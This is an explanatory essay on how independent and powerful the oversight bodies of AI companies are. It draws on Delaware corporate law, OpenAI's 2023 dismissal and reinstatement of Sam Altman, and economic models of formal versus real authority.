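# Formal independence and authority of AI company oversight bodies

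## What makes a company oversight body independent and powerful

Several companies that build advanced AI have set up bodies to check management's safety decisions. These oversight bodies include ordinary boards of directors, board committees, trusts that choose directors, and single officers responsible for risk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can halt the release of a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and became a listed company on 19 November 2026, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) that chooses most of its directors.

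The people who run an AI company usually have strong reasons to ship its products. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, published the day Anthropic listed, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with a commitment to develop AI responsibly. The answer depends partly on independence, meaning freedom from employment, financial, commercial or personal ties that could sway an overseer's judgment. It also depends on formal authority, the legal right to make or block a decision under a charter, contract or law. Neither guarantees real authority, which is actual influence over the company's decisions, whoever holds the legal right.

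### Who runs a company

Open Casebook's *Protecting Your Investment* (2024), a law-school text, explains that shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the officers. The details vary by state, and Delaware matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described this role in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019) as selecting senior officers, controlling their pay, delegating authority to them, making high-level policy and deciding how to raise and spend capital.

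Of the items on that list, delegation matters most for safety. A board can approve every model release itself or leave releases to the chief executive, and Delaware's statute requires neither. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on such questions.

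Shareholders can normally remove a director by majority vote, with or without cause. Under the Delaware Code, however, a company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. AI companies have used this exception. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of seats is not always a majority of votes.

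Share classes can separate ownership from control. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

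A nonprofit can hold the same kind of power. Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only 26% of the equity, Stokel-Walker reports, yet it appoints and removes every director of the company. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that right. It is one of the restructuring agreements, the commitments OpenAI made that month to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out its directors, so anyone tracing control further up has to find out who picks the foundation's board.

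In many technology companies, a founder has the power to choose the directors. Stock exchanges treat a listed company as a controlled company when one holder controls the election of directors, and they exempt it from some of their independence rules, including the rule that most directors must be independent. Delaware law defines a controlling stockholder more broadly, as anyone who has a majority of the votes, has the right to name a majority of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial power to dominate in practice. Even directors with no other ties to the controller may owe their seats to that person.

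Boards do much of their work through committees. Under Delaware law, a board committee can exercise nearly all the powers of the full board, except changing the bylaws and approving matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Only directors can sit on a board committee, so a panel of outside experts is not one and does not automatically get a board's powers. A committee's powers come from a board resolution or the bylaws, so the same board may be able to take them back, whereas an agreement with a regulator is harder to undo.

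A board observer attends board meetings and receives the papers but does not vote. Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation since September 2026, is an observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company. Gasaway and Winter write in *The Board Observer* that, unlike directors, observers owe the company no fiduciary duty and get their rights entirely from a contract. That contract often bars them from seeing privileged legal advice and trade secrets. Observers are common in private companies but extremely rare in listed ones. In a January 2024 survey, 82% of venture capital funds reported using them.

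### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for the benefit of others. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, describes two of them. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to ensure the company obeys the law, so the duty covers safety most clearly where the law requires it. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide.

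Courts enforce both duties with restraint. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly. Judges generally find a breach of the duty of care only when directors were grossly negligent. This deference gives a good deal of legal protection both to a board that holds back a profitable model and to one that releases a model too early.

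OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The standard for meeting this duty is not demanding. Directors meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

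The public also cannot enforce the balance under this statute. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only stockholders can sue. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication. PBC status therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but whether they do depends on who they are and who chose them.

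### Five structural markers

Five features of an oversight body are visible in documents, at least to someone who can get hold of them.

| Marker | Question | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the members, and who can remove them? | Company charter, share terms, trust agreement |
| Ties | What jobs, money, business or personal links connect members to the company and its leaders? | Independence questionnaires, securities filings |
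| Decision rights | Can the body advise, delay, veto or dismiss? | Committee charter, board resolutions, agreements with regulators |
| Information rights | What must management tell the body, and when? | Committee charter, observer contract |
| Resources | What staff, budget and lawyers does the body have? | Committee charter, budget |

Who appointed a director and whether the director has ties to the company are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A founder can hand-pick a director who has never worked for the company or taken its money. Under Delaware law, when a deal involving a conflict of interest is disputed, nomination by an interested person is not by itself evidence that a director lacks independence. Someone assessing a safety board has good reason to be stricter, because the power to remove a director can discourage dissent even when no money is involved.

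An oversight body's decision rights can range from giving non-binding advice to dismissing the chief executive. A right to delay a release is stronger than advice because it allows time for more testing, and a veto can stop the release altogether. The power of dismissal goes further because the chief executive makes most of the company's other decisions, but it is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model.

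Gasaway and Winter note that Delaware courts give directors "unfettered access" to company information. But a director who does not know that a safety test went badly will not know to ask for the results, so it matters whether management has a duty to report particular events by a set deadline. Directors also depend on what management chooses to send them. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although the State of Delaware says it expects them to read those reports critically.

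An oversight body needs resources to examine critically what the company tells it. A part-time committee with no technical staff can hardly re-run a model evaluation, and it may have to ask the people it oversees to explain the results. It also needs access to its own lawyers, because the company's usual lawyers represent the company and normally take instructions from its managers. Delaware courts consider whether directors sought expert legal or financial advice when they judge whether the directors acted with due care.

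The same five questions apply to an individual officer's reporting line, meaning whom the officer answers to and, in particular, who can appoint, pay and dismiss them. Delaware law lets a company set how it chooses its officers through its bylaws or its board. A chief risk officer who answers to the chief executive may have a large staff and excellent information but still risk their career by objecting to a launch.

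Outsiders can answer only some of these questions. Stockholders have the best legal route to answers. Delaware's inspection law, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, lets them demand records including board and committee minutes, the papers given to directors, and directors' independence questionnaires. Everyone else has to rely on what companies publish. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed."

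### What stock exchanges count as independence

When a listed company calls a director independent, it usually means the director has passed a stock exchange test. Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* summarises the rules of the two main American exchanges. Both automatically exclude the company's employees, partners in its outside auditor, and directors who have received, or whose family members have received, more than $120,000 in compensation from the company, with some exceptions. The New York Stock Exchange also tells the company's own board to judge whether a director has any other material relationship with the company, such as a commercial, banking, consulting, charitable or family link.

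These tests work best on jobs and payments, and they can miss other ties. A director might run a business that depends on early access to an AI company's models but pays too little for that access to trigger automatic exclusion. Friendships and shared investments are even harder to catch. Delaware's courts have considered both when deciding whether directors could fairly judge a claim against a colleague. Directors & Boards' *Director independence after Zynga* recounts a 2015 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that a close friendship could undermine a director's independence. The court pointed to a friendship that had lasted 50 years, whereas a "thin social-circle friendship" would not be enough.

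A year later the same court considered the board of Zynga, an online games company controlled by its founder, Mark Pincus. The lower court had found at least five of the nine directors disinterested and independent of him. According to Business Law Today, the Supreme Court disagreed about three of them, which left six of the nine with a personal interest or without independence. One of the three, Ellen Siminoff, co-owned an airplane with Pincus, and the majority inferred a close friendship from it. The court also held that Zynga's chief executive lacked independence because Pincus controlled his livelihood, and a risk officer's reporting line matters for the same reason.

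Judges can reasonably disagree about such ties. Justice Karen Valihura dissented in the Zynga case, which she called close. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Director Independence* (2017), she thought the shared airplane showed only a business relationship, and that the other two directors' links as venture capitalists were too weak to raise a reasonable doubt about their independence.

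Delaware has since given the exchange tests more weight. Under a 2025 law, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's criteria, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). However, the law is about self-dealing, and a decision to release a risky model is rarely self-dealing in that sense. Under PBC law, owning stock also does not by itself give a director a conflict when balancing profit against the public benefit, although a large shareholding may be a worrying tie for a director who oversees safety.

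### Independence without authority, and authority without independence

A body can do well on ties and badly on decision rights, or the other way round.

| | Can decide on a release | Can only advise |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent of management** | A committee of outside directors with a veto | An outside advisory panel |
| **Part of management** | A chief executive who approves releases | A staff safety group |

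The outside panel can speak freely, but management can ignore its advice. The chief executive can stop a launch alone but has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. The bottom row describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and that the chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI intends its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to provide the independent veto that this process lacks.

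Even the top left cell describes only legal rights, which can differ greatly from influence, as the Tibet Pharmaceuticals case shows. The company's share-offering documents named two board observers who had no vote but might "significantly influence the outcome" of board decisions. The trial judge thought this arguably gave them more influence than any single director. The Third Circuit reversed the ruling because the securities law at issue depended on formal power. The trial judge's point is more useful for assessing whether an AI company will hold back a dangerous model.

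Economists have a theory of why a body with the legal right to decide can have little influence in practice, and banks and other listed companies provide some evidence of when the five markers correspond to influence. The best-known test at an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned four days later.

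## OpenAI's board and the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's directors used one of the strongest powers an overseer can hold, the power to dismiss the chief executive, when they fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. A law firm later found that they had acted within their authority. Much more evidence about those days has since come out through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, filed against the company and its leaders in 2024. Several of the people involved in the events testified under oath.

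### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it needed far more money for computing, so it set up a for-profit company that capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board kept control. This arrangement was supposed to put the mission before investors' returns, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* from the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

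OpenAI's directors were freer than those of an ordinary company. They answered to no shareholders and filled vacancies themselves. Microsoft, which made its first investment of $1 billion in 2019, had no seat on the board. Because the directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, they could in principle sacrifice the company's value for it. A simple majority could dismiss the chief executive.

In November 2023 the board had six members.

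| Director | Main job | Notable ties | On 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Employee; legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund | Lost his job and board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Employee and co-founder | Lost his board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Employee and co-founder with equity | Voted for dismissal |
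| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe app offers OpenAI's and rivals' models | Voted for dismissal |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No equity in OpenAI | Voted for dismissal |
| Helen Toner | Researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University | No equity in OpenAI; past link to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | Voted for dismissal |

When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it described a majority of the board as independent and said that the independent directors held no equity. That was true of the four directors who remained, but until that day employees had held three of the six seats. The three outsiders could not form a majority alone, so they needed one of Altman's colleagues, Sutskever, to join them in dismissing him.

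At Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the outside directors' ties. She asked about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, of which he had only vague knowledge, and about Holden Karnofsky, who had been associated with that organisation and is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Most independence tests cover employment or financial ties to a company's management, and none of these connections is such a tie to OpenAI's management. They show that a director can be independent of the company and still have personal or professional connections to a rival.

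The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in July. The third was Shivon Zilis, an executive who had served since 2020. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports her testimony that she has four children with Musk. In a February 2023 text message that OpenAI's side introduced at the trial, she told a friend that she had to resign because Musk's own AI effort had become well known.

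These departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". During that time, the number of directors willing to use their formal authority over the chief executive changed, though the authority itself did not.

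### From dismissal to reinstatement

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when he joined a video call on 17 November and Sutskever told him he was fired. According to 中国企业家杂志, Altman asked how he could help. The board then announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities.

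The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit instead (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*).

According to Sutskever, the company's executives soon confronted the board, saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense for a board whose duty is to a mission, since a company that pursued the mission badly might be worse than none, but it was hard to tell that to employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were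 not among them.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said he was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

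Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The former head of the software site GitHub had reportedly turned down the interim job, according to Search Engine Journal's running chronology.

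Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported. In a letter to the board, OpenAI employees threatened to leave for the new Microsoft unit unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed, 凤凰网科技 reports. Bret Taylor, who chaired the next board, later put the share at "over 95% of employees", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), which would be at least 730 people. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

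The employees also had money at stake. A pending share sale led by the investment firm Thrive Capital valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let staff sell some of their equity. Investors would hardly have paid that price for a company without its chief executive and most of its researchers. The sale went ahead in early 2024, after Altman's return. It is impossible to say how many employees signed the letter out of loyalty, how many for the money and how many because their colleagues had.

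On 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not at first regain their board seats. Microsoft later received an observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

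### What the directors had been told

Toner gave her first long account in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. The Daily Journal reported that she repeated the point in a video deposition played at the trial, and added that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things".

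OpenAI's leaders do not appear to have contested that the board heard late about ChatGPT, but they dispute what it means. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Few people at the company expected much of it, and one employee recalled a betting pool on the number of first-week users in which the highest guess was 100,000. Management could reasonably have thought the launch too minor to report to the board. That defence would be stronger if the board had had an agreed list of events that management must report, because the directors and the chief executive could then have debated what belonged on it beforehand.

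Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund bears more directly on independence. The fund invested in young AI companies, and Altman was its legal owner. Toner said he never told the board this while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's rules required most directors to have no financial stake in the for-profit business, and that majority was easier to reach if Altman counted towards it. OpenAI answered that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. It said it had put the fund in his name because this was the quickest way to set it up, and had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, the directors needed to know about the arrangement to judge it.

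In her third example, Toner said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She has not published the details, so outsiders have to look for them in other people's evidence.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. He said in his deposition that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions about his removal "disappear". At the trial in May 2026,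 he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever said that most or perhaps all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had also passed on her account of why Altman left an earlier job. He did not check it with the colleague who had told her, because he "fully believed" her. He named people the directors might want to interview but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. Asked whether relying on such material had been a mistake, he called it "an invitation for further investigation".

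One section of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November, and the internal deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. In 2026, Murati testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. She is a better witness to this than Sutskever because Altman made the statement to her.

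Her answer does not settle the most important fact, which is whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether it had, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that it needed none. He put this to David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, who said that a board could not accept such conduct. But Schizer was answering on assumed facts, and it was not his job to establish whether they were true, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained.

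The accusations partly share a source. Sutskever, Murati and the outside directors all doubted Altman's honesty, but Murati had supplied most of what Sutskever sent to the directors. The outside directors had witnessed first-hand only what Altman had and had not told them. At least two of them have testified consistently on that point. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes testimony from former directors that they removed him for "a pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

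Altman rejected the charge under cross-examination. Molo opened by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and he said, "I believe so." When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that." Taylor and Summers had also defended him in their reply to Toner and McCauley, writing that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. Their account was based on how he treated their own board, which had taken office knowing what had happened to the previous one, so it was not first-hand evidence of what he had told their predecessors.

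In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. The verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman in 2023, because the jury did not have to decide that question. Musk also owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers had a strong incentive to bring out the testimony most damaging to Altman.

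### The WilmerHale review

The November 2023 settlement included an outside investigation. On 8 December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. It found that the decision did not stem from concerns about safety, security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told its investors, customers or partners. It also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately described the decision and the reasons for it, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters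 that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed.

The firm also criticised how the directors dismissed Altman. They acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They believed that dismissing him would ease the company's internal management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI.

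OpenAI's leaders have since relied on the finding about safety. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. This does not really contradict Toner, who had herself dismissed speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board. She complained that the directors could not believe what Altman told them. Some of what they doubted concerned safety procedures. A board that gets wrong information about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, so a loss of trust in the chief executive can be a safety problem even when no dangerous model is involved.

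The review has other limits. OpenAI never published the report, so outsiders cannot tell which accusations WilmerHale examined or which it believed. The summary does not mention ChatGPT's launch, the startup fund or the deployment safety board. Taylor and Summers, who chaired the special committee, were also judging the settlement that had brought Altman back and given them their board seats. A finding that the dismissal had been right would have been very awkward for everyone who had agreed to reverse it. That does not make Taylor and Summers biased, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

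WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is also narrow, because few boards are ever obliged to dismiss a chief executive. Whether reasonable directors could have chosen to dismiss him is a more useful question, and WilmerHale sided with the old board on it.

When the review ended, Altman rejoined the board along with three new outside directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more committees. Later that year it added a committee on safety and security. The hotline addresses a weakness of 2023, when the directors depended on screenshots that two executives passed to them in secret. None of these changes would make it easier for a board to resist pressure from the staff.

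### Why the dismissal failed

People have explained the failure in at least four ways. The directors may have lacked power over the staff and investors, good information, or a decent plan. They may also have been wrong about Altman, in which case his return corrected a mistake. These explanations can overlap, but we would expect somewhat different evidence for each.

If power decided the outcome, the directors would have given way because of threats to leave, without learning anything new about Altman. The order of events fits this closely. Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter came first, the directors agreed to rehire him a day or so later, and the inquiry into his conduct did not start until December. Murati gave the same explanation in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back, according to 凤凰网科技. She has an interest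 in that view, since it justifies what she did, but the directors plainly came to fear something similar.

OpenAI's mission further weakened the board's position. Directors with a duty to humanity might accept the end of OpenAI if that stopped a dangerous project, but this project would probably have continued at Microsoft, with much the same people and no nonprofit above them. The board would have lost control of the technology while doing very little to make it safer.

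Nobody knows how many employees would have left, because the directors settled before anyone had to. The directors lost on the main issue, but their legal authority still gave them bargaining power. They could refuse to sign a settlement, and they used this to keep Altman and Brockman off the new board for the time being, keep D'Angelo on it, and get an outside investigation.

The directors acted late, relied on a few insiders and struggled to prove their case, as one would expect if they were poorly informed. Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman always had an innocent explanation for each incident. When it did act, it depended heavily on Sutskever's memo, which contained untested second-hand claims. The directors' legal right to see company records was of little use if they feared that asking for them would alert Altman. Poor information explains the timing of the dismissal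 and the thin public case better than it explains Altman's reinstatement. Better evidence might have persuaded some employees not to sign the open letter, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the share sale.

The evidence that the board prepared poorly is the least disputed because it comes from both sides. WilmerHale described a hasty decision made without warning. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgement given that they had just been through the company's most successful year under Altman. The directors also put Murati in charge without securing her support for the firing. Toner later testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would determine the outcome. If so, spending a few days winning her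 support might have helped the board more than any power it held under the bylaws.

Yet the directors had a reason for their secrecy. Altman was also a director, and by Toner's account he had started lying to other board members in late October to get her removed. He was angry about a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever, who also thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate", admitted that he had at one point supported her removal. Without her, employees would have held three of the five remaining seats. If the directors had consulted Microsoft, the executives or the staff, they might therefore have lost their majority before they could vote. But their secrecy also left them without allies once they had announced the vote.

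The decision to rehire Altman came before any investigation, so the directors cannot have reversed course because an inquiry had shown them to be wrong. Later evidence on whether the dismissal was a mistake is mixed. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not require removal gives some support to the view that it was, as does Sutskever's admission that he had only second-hand knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo episode. However, Murati and at least two former directors have since repeated under oath their doubts about Altman's honesty. Murati had worked for his return, and she seems to have believed both that he had misled her and that the company could not survive without him. Many of the employees who signed the letter had no way to judge whether he had misled her, because the board had told them almost nothing.

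Power therefore best explains why the directors gave way, though their lack of preparation probably made the defeat faster and more complete. It is much harder to say whether a well-prepared board would have won. Publishing specific reasons, securing a successor and talking to Microsoft first might have split the staff and made Microsoft hesitate, but the researchers would still have been free to leave, with a rich company ready to hire them. Toner and McCauley concluded in an article in The Economist, quoted by Hetzner, that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." One badly prepared dismissal is thin evidence for so general a claim, but it does show that a board can be free of financial ties, have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, and still be unable to make the dismissal last a week.

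## Why a body with legal power may have little influence

OpenAI's directors lost their fight with management in public. Most overseers with little influence never fight management, because they approve whatever it proposes. Economists explain this by what overseers know and what would happen to them if they refused. Sociologists add that organisations sometimes set up oversight bodies mainly to look responsible. But a body that never blocks anything may still have influence if managers avoid making proposals it would reject.

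### Who knows enough to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of the gap between the two kinds of authority. One party has the right to decide, while another investigates the options and makes a proposal. The paper's first example is a board and its management. In an AI company, the options might be different ways of releasing a new model.

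At the start, both sides face at least three possible projects that they cannot tell apart. At least one is so bad that neither side would want to choose at random, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. Each side then tries to find out what the projects are worth. The overseer learns everything with probability E and management with probability e; otherwise, they learn nothing. Either side can improve its chances by working harder, but each further gain takes more effort.

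Management then makes a recommendation and the overseer decides. If the overseer is informed, it picks the project it likes best, whatever management wants. If only management is informed, the overseer approves management's proposal, because management's favourite project benefits the overseer on average, while a blind choice could be disastrous. In that case, management has real authority even though the overseer holds all the formal authority. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

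The overseer gets B from its own favourite project but an average of only αB from management's favourite. The number α is above 0 and no more than 1, and it measures how well management's choices serve the overseer. Management likewise gets b from its own favourite and an average of βb from the overseer's. The expected payoffs are:

- Overseer: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the overseer's cost of learning
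- Management: E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b − management's cost of learning

Suppose a safety committee has a 20% chance of learning independently about a launch, and management has a 90% chance of being informed. The committee's own judgment decides 20% of cases. Management is informed in 90% of the remaining 80%, so its proposal decides 72% of all cases. Now suppose the committee hires technical staff, who raise its chance of learning to 60%. The table compares the two situations, with B set at 100 and the costs of learning left out.

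| | Committee informed with probability 0.2 | Committee informed with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's judgment decides | 20% | 60% |
| Management's proposal decides | 72% | 36% |
| Neither side is informed, so no launch | 8% | 4% |
| Committee's payoff if α = 0.5 | 56 | 78 |
| Committee's payoff if α = 0.9 | 84.8 | 92.4 |

An overseer needs its own experts most when it has the most reason to doubt management. The committee has the same legal powers in both columns, but the extra staff gain it 22 points when management's choices serve it poorly and fewer than 8 when they serve it well.

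Overseers can also be uninformed because they have too much to supervise or too little time. Aghion and Tirole show that overseers are more likely to approve a decision after a cursory look the more urgent it is. They note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. A committee that first hears about a model a week before its launch is in much the same position. A manager whose plan would not survive scrutiny might submit it late on purpose, so a late proposal is a reason for closer review.

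### What closer supervision costs

In this model, supervision weakens management's incentive to do its own research, because management benefits fully from that research only when the overseer is uninformed. The incentive is proportional to 1 − E, which the new staff in the example cut from 0.8 to 0.4. If management responds by preparing less carefully, the committee gets fewer good proposals in the cases where it still depends on management.

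Whether this matters depends on how much the two sides agree. With α at 0.9, the committee ends up worse off than before if management's probability of being informed falls from 0.9 to below about 0.69. With α at 0.5, no drop in management's effort can cancel the gain, because the committee's own judgment alone is worth 60 points, more than the previous total of 56.

The argument about initiative concerns the search for good options when nobody knows beforehand which ones are bad, so it does not extend to all oversight. Aghion and Tirole contrast this search with ordinary monitoring, such as checking for embezzlement, where everyone knows what misconduct looks like and more checking improves behaviour. Checking that a team ran a required safety test is closer to ordinary monitoring. The worry about initiative applies better to open questions, such as how to design a new safeguard.

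Managers may also respond to a strong overseer by telling it less. In the 1997 model, a manager gains from helping the overseer investigate only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, management would volunteer information only if it expected to gain more than 90% as much from the overseer's choice as from its own preferred option.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) reaches a similar result for boards that both advise and monitor a chief executive. A chief executive who shares more information gets better advice but is also monitored more closely, because the board knows more. Independent directors monitor more strictly, so the chief executive may be reluctant to share information with them. A board friendly to management can therefore be the better choice.

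Independent directors added to make an AI company safer might know less than the old directors, because the chief executive may choose to tell them less. A duty to report failed safety tests removes some of that choice. The case for a board that is friendly to the chief executive also depends on the value of the board's advice, which matters less for a committee whose main job is oversight.

An uninformed overseer can sometimes still influence a decision. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that their rubber-stamping result depends on management's favourite project never being worse for the overseer than doing nothing. If one of the serious options would do real harm, the overseer can refuse to approve anything until management produces evidence that rules that option out. This situation seems closer to a decision about a potentially dangerous AI model. Refusing works only if the overseer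 can verify the evidence, though. A committee can have someone re-run a test from its records, but it can do little to check an assurance that the team feels comfortable.

### Powers that cost too much to use

Even a well-informed overseer may let a decision stand because overruling it would do too much harm. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which the overseer can reverse a decision only after management has begun to carry it out, and the reversal itself does damage. The overseer then steps in only when the decision would do more damage than the reversal. In an AI company, a reversal can drive away staff and investors, a risk OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

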